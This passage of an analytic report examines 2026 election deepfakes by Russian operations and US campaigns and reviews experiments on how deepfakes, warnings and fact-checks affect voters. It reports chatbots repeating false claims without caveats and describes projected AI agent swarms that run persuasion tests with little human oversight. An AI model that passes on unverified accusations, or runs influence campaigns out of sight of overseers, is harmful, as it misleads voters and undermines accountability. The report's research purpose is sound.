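A few days later the operation tried a simpler method against Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate in Ohio. The makers took a genuine local news broadcast, dubbed it with a synthetic voice and added pictures of Brown's former staff, including an intern to whom they attributed an allegation she had never made. Farid described the method as "fairly low-tech". They altered a broadcast in Maine the same way to attack the Democratic candidate Troy Jackson. The stations whose broadcasts they used said the claims were false.

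Within two weeks, the operators had tried a fabricated witness and a dubbed newsreader. They could not learn much from comparing the two, because the candidate, the state and the accounts that spread each video also differed. Linvill called the accusation against Talarico recycled. It closely repeated the one against Walz, which had drawn many views. The operators may have reused it for that reason, but both candidates were former teachers, and anyone looking for a slur on a teacher might have thought of it.

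Better technology also didn't bring a larger audience than in 2024. The highest count for Talarico was 1.3 million, below the millions for Walz. This comparison doesn't support the idea that more convincing faces spread further, but it doesn't prove that the new video was worse either, because a vice-presidential candidate naturally attracts more attention than a Senate candidate.

### What the chatbots repeated

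On the morning after the videos appeared, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. So did Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, though the pages it cited did not mention the claim.

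The question was awkward to answer because someone had made an accusation. A good answer would have been that an account had posted one and that nobody had confirmed who was behind it. The tools repeated the claim without that warning.

Jessica Brandt, who used to direct the US government's centre on foreign influence and wrote the council's article, attributes the failure to a data void. When a claim is new, the only pages about it may be the ones that spread it, and a chatbot that searches the web will find those. Search engines have had the same problem for years. She also thinks that a chatbot gives a claim the authority of an answer and can carry it to more people than any meme could. The data void explanation is plausible, but her point about reach is harder to assess because nobody has published how many people asked a chatbot about Talarico that morning. The number may have been tiny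 beside the hundreds of thousands of views on X. She adds that Storm-1516 may have benefited without aiming at chatbots.

Tests of how often chatbots repeat propaganda have given very different results:

- In March 2025, Maxwell (2025), in *Russia Is 'Grooming' Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources*, reported that NewsGuard had found the ten leading chatbots repeating claims from Russian propaganda sites.
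- In July 2026, chatbots were still citing a Russian outlet under European sanctions, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026).
- In August, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines, and the chatbots challenged the false claims more often. As Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, describes, every chatbot saw through the question of why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.
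- In October, Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and the French model Mistral Large had repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% and 71% of 128 answers each.

The last two results conflict less than they seem to. Reporters around the world had covered the shelling of the monastery, so a chatbot could find the truth. The Global Disinformation Index chose subjects that the mainstream press had barely covered, so its 70% is a fair estimate for such subjects but far too high for ordinary questions about the news.

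A claim about a Senate candidate in a close race stays in such a gap only briefly. Lead Stories and Graphika published their findings on Talarico the day after the videos appeared. A claim about a small town or a little-known official might stay in one for years, which gives operators a reason to prefer obscure subjects.

### Clips for fact-checkers

Matryoshka began by sending its fakes to the people most likely to expose them. From autumn 2023 its accounts on X posted forged clips and screenshots with the logos of well-known news outlets. Other accounts in the network then replied to newsrooms and fact-checkers and asked them to verify the material. Antibot4Navalny, a group that tracks pro-Russian bots, named the operation after the Russian nesting doll because the bots hide behind one another. CheckFirst, the Finnish company that studied the Social Design Agency's advertisements, called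 it Operation Overload and found that the operation had approached more than 800 organisations.

The obvious purpose was to waste fact-checkers' time, but the operators may also have wanted the debunking itself, because a newspaper that debunks a forged clip describes it to readers who would not otherwise have come across it. Like the press cuttings the Social Design Agency collected, a debunking gave them a visible, dated result but did not show whether anyone believed the clip.

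CheckFirst and Reset Tech, a non-profit group in London, counted the items the operation made, including videos, pictures and fake web pages. There were 230 in the year to June 2024 and 587 in the eight months to May 2025, so the monthly average rose from about 19 to about 73. Most of the later items involved AI. In one, the makers added a cloned voice to a real video of a French academic so that she seemed to urge Germans to riot.

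AI probably made much of this increase possible, as it had at DC Weekly. It can't be the whole explanation, because the 2024 American election and the 2025 German election both fell in the later period and would have given the operators more to do anyway.

The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) describes 16 videos the network released in September 2026. All carried the CNN logo, and in them Julia Roberts, Christopher Lloyd, Sarah Jessica Parker and others seemed to denounce Democrats as criminals. Most used the same script, in which the celebrity had learned something so disturbing that they could no longer vote Democratic. Each video ended by asking viewers to share it. All 16 appeared on X within two days, nearly as many items as the operation had made in an average month of its first year.

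The New Voice of Ukraine's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that the network also imitated the BBC and the *Times* on X and the smaller platform Bluesky. It targeted Democrats running for the Senate in nine states, but American officials thought the Russian campaign was smaller and less coordinated than some earlier ones.

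Since 2023 the operators had replaced captions and anonymous narrators with famous faces and begun addressing voters directly, but they still used the borrowed logo. It isn't clear that the faces helped. Robert De Niro, who appeared in one of the fakes, has publicly attacked Donald Trump for years, so an American who knows anything about De Niro's politics would have good reason to doubt the clip. Researchers who tested a fake Elizabeth Warren scandal had found that the more startling a fake's content is, the less people believe it.

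The September release was poorly designed as an experiment, whether or not the operators meant it as one. Because all 16 celebrities had the same script, the operators could have found out which face drew the most interest. But they put two videos in each post, and X displays a view count for the post, not for each video.

### Two hundred thousand views in an hour

In October 2026 Bloomberg reported, according to Meduza, that fake engagement had inflated the view counts of the Russian bots' posts on X. A clip could reach 200,000 views in its first hour and then gain no more. The posts drew almost no likes or reposts. If 200,000 people had watched a clip and only one in a thousand had liked it, it would have had 200 likes.

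The Pentagon-linked site *Entorno Diario* also seems to have bought views, but through advertising, which shows a post to people, whereas automated views may reach no one.

An operator learns nothing about an audience from view counts made up mostly of fake views. Suppose a supplier promises 200,000 views and delivers within 2% of that, or 4,000 views either way. If one clip attracts 500 real viewers and another 1,500, the second has done three times as well, but the difference of 1,000 is smaller than the supplier's possible error. The operator would learn more from the near absence of likes, or from a view count that stops rising after an hour, since both are typical of a clip that real people are not sharing. The staff who arrange the fake views presumably know this.

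They may have other reasons for inflating the count. A large number can make users think a clip is worth watching and journalists think it is worth writing about. It also looks impressive in a report to Moscow, though no published document shows who arranged the false views or what they told their superiors about them.

Bloomberg's finding also casts some doubt on the Talarico figures. Storm-1516 used bots in the first minutes after the video appeared, and nobody outside X can say what share of the later views was automated. However, real accounts with real followers shared the video, which rarely happened with Matryoshka's posts.

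### Flags over towns still held by Ukraine

The first deepfake of the full-scale war, a crude 2022 video of Volodymyr Zelensky surrendering, failed partly because he could go on camera and deny it. In 2026 NewsGuard reported deepfakes of lawmakers calling for surrender. These avoid two of the obstacles that defeated the earlier fake, because few people know the voice of an ordinary member of parliament, and a denial by one would reach a much smaller audience.

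Russian soldiers also use the technology to claim places they have not taken. Bern (2026), in *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine*, reported for the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that maps the front line, that Russian sources increasingly use AI-made or AI-altered video for this purpose. By November the institute had identified 35 such videos.

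The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* investigation, describes several deepfakes. In the best-known case, commanders told Vladimir Putin in October that they had captured Dobropillya, a city in eastern Ukraine, and the Russian defence ministry circulated footage of a soldier waving a flag from a ruined building. Ruslan Leviev, who heads an open-source investigation group, noticed that the flag suddenly jumps so that its opposite edge is attached to the pole. Nearly three weeks after Putin announced the capture, Ukrainian troops still held lines inside the city. In another clip, from July, an oversized soldier stands with a flag outside the village of Bilyi Kolodyaz and then vanishes. The ministry claimed the village a week later, when Ukraine's general staff said the nearest Russian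 forces were 10 kilometres away.

Daniel Mealie, who leads the institute's work on satellite and map evidence, thinks individual units made the fakes on their own initiative. He also sees them as part of a wider effort to make a Russian victory look inevitable. Both may be true, since the ministry reposted several clips it had not ordered. The *Financial Times* found that units often fake such videos when their commanders press them for results. One of its sources described a claim passing from colonel to general to the general staff and then to Putin, by which time the troops might already be retreating. Orders for the next attack then assume that the troops still hold the ground.

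A unit in that position mainly needs to convince its own superiors. It learns quickly whether a video worked, because they either accept it or don't, and a repost by the ministry is an even better result. Russian pro-war bloggers openly mocked some of the clips, but that need not trouble a commander whose report has already gone up the chain. The makers have little reason to fix a flag that jumps from one edge to the other if the crude version convinces the people who give the orders.

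Soldiers could fake the capture of a town before AI. Ukraine's military says that Russian infantry sneak into the outskirts of towns in pairs, film themselves with a flag, and often die there. An AI-generated video can replace this staged footage for very little money or effort, without risking soldiers' lives. It probably convinces nobody who would have doubted the staged version, so any gain in persuasion is hard to see.

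### The fake with a label

Seven months before the Russian videos, on 11 March 2026, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which runs the Republican Party's Senate campaigns, released an advertisement under its own name in which an AI-generated Talarico reads out the real candidate's old posts. The Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026) was the first report of it. According to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026), the fake Talarico also comments on the posts, adding "So true. So true." after a sentence about "radicalised white men".

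The 85-second video is labelled "AI GENERATED". Critics quoted in IBTimes UK's *Republicans Release AI Deepfake of James Talarico* thought the label easy to miss, and Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called it all but invisible in the group's *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections*. CNN's Daniel Dale reported that none of the committee's earlier advertisements had shown a fake candidate talking so realistically for so long. An expert he consulted found the face and voice very good apart from a slight mismatch between sound and picture.

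The committee's fake was therefore at least as polished as the Russian one, and it was harder to refute because it was based on posts Talarico had written. He could object to the staging and the added comments but not deny the posts, whereas the real pupil could truthfully say that the accusation was invented. Viewers of the advertisement could also find out who had made it, which gave them a reason to discount it, while the Russian operators had hidden their role from their viewers.

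Other groups also used AI openly. PolitiFact counted six AI-made advertisements against Talarico from Citizens for Sanity within several days. One showed him as a dishevelled street preacher, with a woman hurrying children past him.

An open campaign has better ways to learn than a covert one. The Republican committee could commission experiments on voters under its own name, which Storm-1516 could not. An open campaign also keeps its accounts and followers after an advertisement ends. The committee had been making AI versions of other Democrats since 2025, so it had time to compare them, though it has published no results.

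### Reading an election result

The election result could not have shown whether the video about Talarico worked, despite the election-day headline of Shalev (2026), *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we’ll fund out if it worked*. If he had lost narrowly, he might have lost by as much without the video. If he had won, he might have won by more without it, or the video might have won him sympathy from voters who disliked seeing him slandered.

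Even a strong effect would be too small to detect. Texans are about one in eleven Americans, so if the 1.3 million views had come from 1.3 million different Americans, perhaps 118,000 of them would have been Texans, many of whom do not vote. If 100,000 Texas voters saw the video, a generous estimate, and one in twenty of them switched from Talarico to his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, those 5,000 switched votes would change the margin by 10,000. With a turnout similar to the 8.4 million or so in the 2018 Texas Senate election, that is 0.12 percentage points. Final polls are commonly wrong by two or three points, about twenty times as much, so nobody could find the shift by comparing the result with the forecasts, although it could still decide an extremely close race.

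Comparing the states the Russians targeted with the others does not solve the problem, because the operators chose competitive races, which differ from safe ones in their candidates, spending and the attention they get. Storm-1516 aimed its October videos at three Senate candidates, far too few for these differences to average out.

Even if Talarico's support had fallen suddenly in late October, the video would have been only one of many possible causes. A week before it appeared, fact-checkers were already examining a security-camera picture that Lead Stories' *Image Is NOT Real Time-Stamped Surveillance Camera Footage From James Talarico's House* (2026) found to be AI-made. Matryoshka's clips had covered Texas in September. The Republican committee and Citizens for Sanity had published their own fakes, and the two sides had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on ordinary campaigning.

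The same mistake can also lead to the opposite conclusion, that a deepfake had little effect. The Bulwark's *How to Counter the GOP’s AI Psyops* doubts the effect of an earlier Republican deepfake, in which the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer seemed pleased about a government shutdown. It cites an NBC News poll from a week later, in which 52% of voters blamed Trump and the Republicans for the shutdown and 42% blamed the Democrats. The article may be right that online views do not change minds, but a single poll cannot show this, because the share blaming the Democrats might have been 41% or 43% without the video.

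Alethea's founder, Lisa Kaplan, told NPR that such late posts aim less at changing opinions than at stirring up enough anger or fear to affect who votes. Linvill thought they mostly reinforce what people already believe. Either effect would be harder to detect in an election result than voters switching sides. A voter who becomes more certain of an existing choice doesn't change the count. A supporter who stays at home reduces a candidate's margin by one vote, and one who switches reduces it by two, so the video would have to keep 10,000 of Talarico's supporters at home to have the same effect as 5,000 switches.

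## What experiments with realistic deepfakes found, 2024 to 2026

Experiments can isolate the effect of a fake, as election results cannot, because researchers decide at random who sees it. The experiments of 2018 to 2023 mostly found deepfakes no worse than other lies, but an obvious objection was that the fakes were poor. Studies published since 2024 only partly address that objection, because journals publish slowly. One article published in March 2026 tested videos that people had watched in 2021. The fakes in these newer studies range from a voice actor dubbed over altered lips to AI-made speakers whom most viewers took for real.

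### A student with a laptop

A team at University College Cork asked a first-year student with no special training to make the most convincing political deepfakes he could, using tools he found online. Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025), in *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, tested the deepfakes on 443 people. The stories were plausible but invented scandals about Simon Harris, now Ireland's deputy prime minister, and Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader. Each participant received one fake story among true ones, as text, audio or video, and then said whether they remembered the event and whether they would vote for the politician.

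In *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters, but may not beat plain text* (Hedrih, 2025), 6% of people who read the fake as text said they remembered the fabricated event, compared with 14% for audio or video made with free tools and 25% for a better video from a paid service. If each version had about 110 viewers, that is roughly seven people for text and 28 for the paid video, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

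The effect on voting was less consistent. Hedrih reports that the paid deepfake of Harris lowered people's willingness to vote for him by 23% and the audio alone by 31%, while Murphy and colleagues report a fall of up to 20% in their own summary. The fakes of McDonald made no difference to voting. Because each politician had only one scandal, nobody can tell whether McDonald's supporters were harder to sway or her scandal was less shocking.

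A larger experiment by the same university, with more than 2,000 people and three politicians, found almost no advantage for video. According to The Journal's *People who watched deepfakes of Irish politicians formed false memories of interviews*, 23% of those who watched a deepfake about housing "remembered" it, against 22% of those who read the same story. The deepfake lowered willingness to vote for the politician by 4%, and the text lowered it by 13%. The false memory rate for text was 6% in the smaller experiment, and the rise to 22% is nearly as big as the gap between text and the paid deepfake in that experiment. The choice of story, or how the researchers presented it, seems to matter at least as much as the format.

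In the smaller experiment, about three-quarters of the participants identified the fake once the researchers asked. But a third also said a true story was fake, so some of that success came from general suspicion.

### Cheap fakes against deep ones

The Irish team compared deepfakes with text, and *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) also compared them with cheapfakes, which are made with ordinary editing. Dan showed 2,085 people fakes that tied a fictional, innocent politician to a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. The fake videos substantially damaged people's attitudes, emotions and voting intentions, and it made no difference whether they were deepfakes or cheapfakes. Because she used several scandals, the result is less likely to reflect the quirks of one clip.

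Dan's text-only fakes did no such damage, which contradicts the larger Irish experiment, possibly because a bare written claim about a stranger is easy to dismiss, while a written story about a well-known politician can build on what readers already suspect. Other researchers also disagree about text. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the experiments, lists two in which participants found a fake video more vivid and credible than the written version.

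The evidence on cheapfakes is more consistent. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler compared three kinds of deception that all made the same false claim. In spring 2023 they showed 802 Austrians a Facebook post with a short clip of Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. The genuine clip came from a 2021 interview about Christian values in Europe. The false claim was that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. One group saw the genuine clip under a caption that made this claim. Another saw a cheapfake that spliced in her words from other interviews. A third saw a deepfake, for which a professional imitator recorded the voice and a phone app moved the lips. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, report average answers on scales from 1 to 7:

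| What people saw | Credibility of the post | Belief that she favours Christian refugees | Her integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine clip, true caption | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Genuine clip, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheapfake | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | 2.73 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

The article gives the deepfake's credibility as 2.37, but its confidence intervals and overall average both imply 2.73, so the last two digits were probably swapped.

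The deepfake was made with a phone app in 2023 and, unsurprisingly, was the least credible version. Yet its viewers believed the false claim more than people who saw the genuine clip, by about 0.3 of a standard deviation. The cheapfake had a larger effect, at 0.44. The deepfake also lowered von der Leyen's integrity score by 0.52, which would be almost nine points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with roughly one point for the average American campaign advertisement. But participants had to watch the video and answered immediately afterwards, and the comparison group had watched a different message from the same politician.

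Only the deepfake had a statistically significant effect on the politician's integrity score. But the cheapfake also lowered the score, by 0.31, and the 0.21 difference between the two effects is well within the range of chance. The table therefore doesn't show that only deepfakes harm politicians, and Weikmann and colleagues' results don't conflict with Dan's.

The researchers also asked about three broader false statements, for example that EU rules give Christian refugees special benefits. The deepfakes changed what participants thought of the speaker, but not whether they believed these statements about European policy. In an additional analysis, participants who opposed immigration judged von der Leyen more harshly after the deepfake, perhaps because it showed her promising to protect refugees. This suggests that a deepfake can do harm for reasons its makers did not intend.

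### The same script from a borrowed face

In June 2026, Amacher, Banner and colleagues at Utah Valley University released *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, a study of whether synthetic video can change political opinions in a realistic social media setting. Their fakes were far more convincing, and they made them in a weekend on an old student laptop. Two researchers recorded the same script, and the team used AI to put one researcher's face and voice over the other's.

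In an experiment that TechBuzz News (2026) describes, 632 Americans read about a fictional ballot initiative and said how they would vote. Each then watched one of four videos, real or fake, for or against the initiative, and voted again. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between real and fake videos in how far people changed their minds. Viewers also rated the fake speakers as at least as trustworthy, knowledgeable and persuasive as the real ones.

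Nearly 60% of participants who saw a deepfake thought it was real, and 16% identified it as fake. TechBuzz News reported an 84% chance of believing a deepfake, but that figure counts the quarter or so who were unsure as believers. According to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026), only half of those who saw a real video recognised it as real, so people were slightly more inclined to trust the fakes. Participants were unlikely to know the speakers, just as a voter would not know an invented witness who accuses a candidate.

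The result doesn't fully support KSL's headline. "No significant difference" means that the researchers could not tell two effects apart, and a small study can miss a sizable difference. If the groups were equal, about 316 people saw a real video and about 316 saw a fake one. Suppose the real videos moved 20% of their viewers towards the speaker's side. With groups that size, the researchers would have had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the fakes moved fewer than about 12% or more than about 30%.

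Even if both kinds of video had moved exactly 20%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be

±1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 316) ≈ ±6 percentage points,

so the fakes could be six points worse or six points better. To show that two effects are equal for practical purposes, researchers have to choose in advance how small a gap they would ignore, and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. For a gap of two points they would need at least 3,100 people in each group, about ten times as many.

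The Utah experiment also had no group that voted twice without watching anything. Some people change their answer simply because someone asks them again, and those changes would appear equally after a real video and a fake one. So the result can't show how much either kind of video persuaded people.

A large difference between the two would still have been surprising, since they delivered the same arguments in the same words. Deepfakes let an operator use a speaker who doesn't exist or hasn't agreed to take part. For an unknown speaker, that saves little more than an actor's fee, and Storm-1516, the Russian operation that stages false witnesses, has paid actors for years. The experiment did not cover deepfakes of politicians whom viewers know.

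### Damage from videos that few people believe

*Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) also found that fakes can do harm while inspiring little trust, as Weikmann and colleagues' deepfake did. The experiment, on 1,187 Americans and Dutch people, compared fakes of a prominent Democratic politician that varied in plausibility. Viewers found the plausible fake much more credible, but the implausible ones did more damage to the politician's standing. Earlier research had suggested that operators must choose between a damaging fake and a convincing one. If the 2024 finding is right, they may lose less than expected by choosing the damaging one.

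Viewers who find a deepfake unconvincing may still believe that the footage is real. In *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025) asked 601 people to write down their thoughts after watching one of three fakes of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. In the plausible one she called for the two parties to come closer together. In the others she attacked her own party or praised the Republicans. Those who distrusted the plausible video mostly thought that Pelosi was insincere. Only the implausible versions also made people doubt the footage. On a credibility scale, viewers who think she doesn't mean what she says give the same low score as those who think she never said it, though the first group has been fooled.

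In 2021, Michael Hameleers and three colleagues ran experiments in the United States and the Netherlands that followed people for a week. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026) describes the experiments, and Petrova (2026) summarises their design in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. More than 3,000 adults watched either a genuine speech or a fake with a voice actor's soundtrack. The American fake made Pelosi seem to sympathise with the rioters who broke into the Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme speech against immigration.

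Most viewers in both countries suspected the videos were fake but still thought less of the politicians afterwards. Opinions fell most among people who had liked the politicians at the start, since opponents already thought poorly of them. American viewers who saw the fake twice thought worse of Pelosi than those who saw it once, but did not find it any more believable. They also did not become more favourable to the riot. The von der Leyen fake likewise changed opinions of her but not of the topic she spoke about.

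### A label that says "deepfake"

A label that exposes a fake may not be enough if the fake can do harm without being believed. Clark and Lewandowsky tested this with invented people, so nobody could have seen the videos before. In one experiment, a local official, John Carter, seemed to admit on a hidden camera in a bar that he had taken a bribe. In another, a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Some participants saw a deepfake, and others saw a genuine recording of an actor reading the same script. Before the video, they received no warning, a general warning that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that this video was a deepfake.

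Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, then counted the people who judged the character guilty and gave the video as a reason:

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Bribe, genuine | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Meat, deepfake | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% |
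| Meat, genuine | 83.3% | not tested | 78.9% |

In a comparison group, noise from a slot machine drowned out the official's admission, and only 10.4% judged him guilty. The specific warning therefore removed about half of the video's influence. Some participants could have ignored the warning because they did not believe it, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at those who accepted that the video was fake. Across their three experiments, 45% to 54% of these people still relied on the video to find the person guilty.

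The groups were small. Only 34 people saw the bribe deepfake with a specific warning, which gives a margin of error of about 17 points either way. A bigger problem is that John Carter is fictional, so some participants may have been describing what happened in the story without believing the video was real. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out.

The same two researchers and three others later ran a larger test that comes closer to a real smear. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, gave 1,250 people in Britain a written account of a hit-and-run crash that included a statement from a local politician. Some then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named the politician as the driver. Storm-1516 uses much the same method, with a stranger accusing a politician who never appears. The deepfake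 raised people's belief that the politician was guilty. A warning that the video was a deepfake and its content probably false reduced this belief considerably, but those who read it still thought him guiltier than people who had seen no video.

This politician is also fictional, but he had a part in the story before the video accused him, so participants had some reason to judge the accusation separately. That makes it less likely that they were just playing along.

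### Why one fact-check worked and another did not

Unlike a label, a fact-check usually explains what happened and why the claim is false. In Dan's experiment, a journalistic fact-check substantially reduced the damage to the politician and in some cases eliminated it. In the experiment on Pelosi and Buma, point-by-point corrections made viewers even less likely to believe the videos but, according to Petrova, did nothing to repair the politicians' reputations. A short lesson in spotting false news, which some participants read beforehand, had almost no effect on any outcome.

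The conflicting results most likely come from differences between the clips. Dan's participants had never heard of her politician, so the fake supplied nearly everything they thought about him. Once the fact-check debunked the scandal, they had no other reason to dislike him. Pelosi and Buma were familiar figures, and their faked statements were so out of character that most viewers already doubted them. The corrections mainly confirmed what viewers suspected. Any harm those videos did occurred despite that doubt, so strengthening the doubt would not be expected to undo it. The harm may have come from an unpleasant association, or from a reminder of things people already disliked.

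Timing explains less, because participants in the Pelosi and Buma experiment read the correction immediately after the video, which is close to ideal. Real fact-checks come later. Lead Stories, for instance, took a day to expose the false accusation against James Talarico, and many people who saw the videos probably never read its findings.

The two teams' measures can't account for the difference in their results, since both asked what people thought of the politician. But the choice of question still matters, because Hameleers and his colleagues would have reported that fact-checks work if they had asked only whether people believed the video.

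The two results may also differ less than they appear to, because "did nothing" may again mean only that the researchers found no significant difference. Suppose that in each country 200 people saw the fake with a correction and 200 saw it without. With a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, the researchers could reliably detect only a gap of about seven points or more. They would probably have missed a correction that repaired half of an eight-point loss.

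Clark and Lewandowsky's results complicate the explanation based on familiarity, because the people in their videos were also strangers to viewers, yet a warning did not undo all the damage. This is probably because viewers were told only that the video was fake, and a man in a fake video may still have taken a bribe. A fact-check can also report that the scandal never happened. If so, corrections work best when the target is little known and the correction both exposes the clip and clears the person. Researchers could test this by using the same scandal and fact-check for a famous politician and an unknown one.

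An unknown candidate would still be more vulnerable in practice than a well-known one, because a fact-check repairs the damage only among people who read it. If a fact-check worked perfectly but reached only one viewer in five, four-fifths of the harm would remain.

### How long the damage lasts

The harm to Pelosi and Buma had largely faded by the end of the week. The researchers questioned people at the start, then two and five days later. Few deepfake experiments follow participants over time, so this is the best evidence available on how quickly the effects wear off, though it comes from one team and two clips.

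Murphy and colleagues also followed up with 300 of their participants a week later and found no lasting change in beliefs or memories. The researchers had told everyone the truth at the end of the first session, so this result doesn't show whether the effects would have faded on their own. It is better evidence that a clear explanation from a trusted source has a lasting effect.

If a fifth of the harm remained after five days and it kept fading at the same rate, it would halve about every 2.2 days, and only about 1% would remain after two weeks. A fake released two weeks before polling day would then have almost no effect on people who vote that day, but it could affect early voters. The Talarico videos appeared the day after early voting opened in Texas, so some viewers could have voted within hours of seeing them.

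In a real campaign, the damage could fade more slowly. Opponents may repeat the accusation, and in the American half of the experiment a second viewing deepened the damage. People may also see a story in several places and forget that the source was doubtful. But voters in a campaign also see a lot of competing news, which should help them forget a single clip. An experiment that shows people one video and nothing afterward can't establish which of these matters more.

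### Calling a real video fake

The existence of deepfakes may also help guilty politicians, who can dismiss genuine evidence as fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), using five survey experiments on more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned of a real scandal in which a former politician made an embarrassing or insensitive remark, then read his supposed response. In some versions he suggested that nobody can know what is true any more, and in others he accused his opponents of a smear.

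When the evidence was a written report, politicians who called it "fake news" kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. Williamson notes in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* that this worked on voters of different parties. When the evidence was a video, claiming that nothing can be trusted gained politicians no more support than silence, and accusing opponents had at most a weak effect. In another experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that a fact-check could eliminate the gain in support.

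A later German experiment did find that a politician could benefit from falsely calling a genuine video a deepfake. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel showed 182 people genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring through a speech, and told them the politician was allegedly drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who read the false denial rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher than those who read the apology. They were also more inclined to think the footage had been manipulated. Their trust in the media did not change.

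Schiff and colleagues compared lying about a video with staying silent, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with apologising, which in this case amounts to admitting having been drunk at work. By Grohmann and colleagues' own figures, only 0.20 points of the lie's 1.22-point advantage, about a sixth, came from people doubting the video. Most of the rest could reflect the harm done by confessing. A group that read no response would have separated how much lying helped from how much apologising hurt.

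The audiences differed as well. The German participants, most of them students, watched strangers speak in a foreign language. A slurred voice is also ambiguous evidence. The American participants already found about half of the videos they saw somewhat familiar, and people find it harder to doubt a clip they remember from the news. Falsely calling a real video a deepfake probably works better for an obscure politician than for a famous one.

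Clark and Lewandowsky also tested false claims that came from a warning label rather than from the accused. When they told people that the genuine recording of the bribe was a deepfake, the share who found the official guilty because of it fell from 90% to 66%. A wrong label can thus help a guilty person, which is a reason for platforms to be sure before they apply one. Yet two-thirds still believed the recording, so the label only partly discredited it.

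### From a million views to votes

These results allow a rough estimate of how many votes a fake might change. The figures below are assumptions chosen to show how the calculation works. One column counts a million views as a million different people, and the other attributes nine in ten of those views to bots.

| Step | All views genuine | Nine in ten from bots |
|---|---|---|
| Views by real people | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
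| Local voters (a quarter) | 250,000 | 25,000 |
| Persuadable (5% of those) | 12,500 | 1,250 |
| Switch sides (10% of those) | 1,250 | 125 |
| Still switched on polling day, if a fifth are | 250 | 25 |

Before fading, 1,250 switches would move the margin by 2,500 votes, or 0.03 percentage points in a Texas Senate race with 8.4 million voters.

Under these assumptions, one in 200 local voters who see the fake switches sides, so the margin would move by at most one point even if every voter saw it. A fake that reached 3% of Texan voters would move the margin by at most 0.03 points, but one that reached most of a small town could decide a close council election. Small towns also have fewer reporters to check a fake.

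The result depends heavily on the middle steps. If a fifth of the local voters were persuadable and a fifth of those switched, the total would be 10,000 instead of 1,250. The larger Irish experiment isn't good evidence for the higher number, even though 4% of 250,000 is also 10,000. The 4% was a fall in how willing participants said they were to vote for a politician, just after watching the clip for a researcher. It includes people who would never have voted for that politician and people who would have done so anyway.

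Field evidence points towards the lower end. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports an experiment with far more exposure than one clip provides. However, a shocking accusation about a candidate may move people more than a policy argument does, at least for a few days.

An operator could learn little from such a campaign. The view count would be one million in both columns of the table, and the operator's figures would not show the difference between 1,250 votes and 125.

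## Automated trial and error: simulated audiences and AI agents, 2025 to 2026

Operators learn little when they cannot tell whether they changed 1,250 votes or 125, and human teams are slow to use even the signals they have. Staff must write each version, post it, wait for reactions and agree on what to change. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions with little supervision, could do this work around the clock. Nobody has yet shown that an operation does so on a large scale. The evidence comes from one Chinese company's leaked papers, experiments with chatbots, and simulations in which the audience is also software.

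### Millions of small tests

In the best-known warning, *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (*Science*, January 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argued that a single operator could run thousands of AI personas as a "swarm". The agents in a swarm have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared aim in different words, adapt to reactions as they arrive and need little human oversight. Schroeder and colleagues think a swarm could run "millions of micro-A/B tests", copy the winning versions to its other accounts and start again, far faster than people can.

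They present this as a projection. They expect people to keep steering swarms for now, and they accept that even a self-improving swarm needs measurable feedback.

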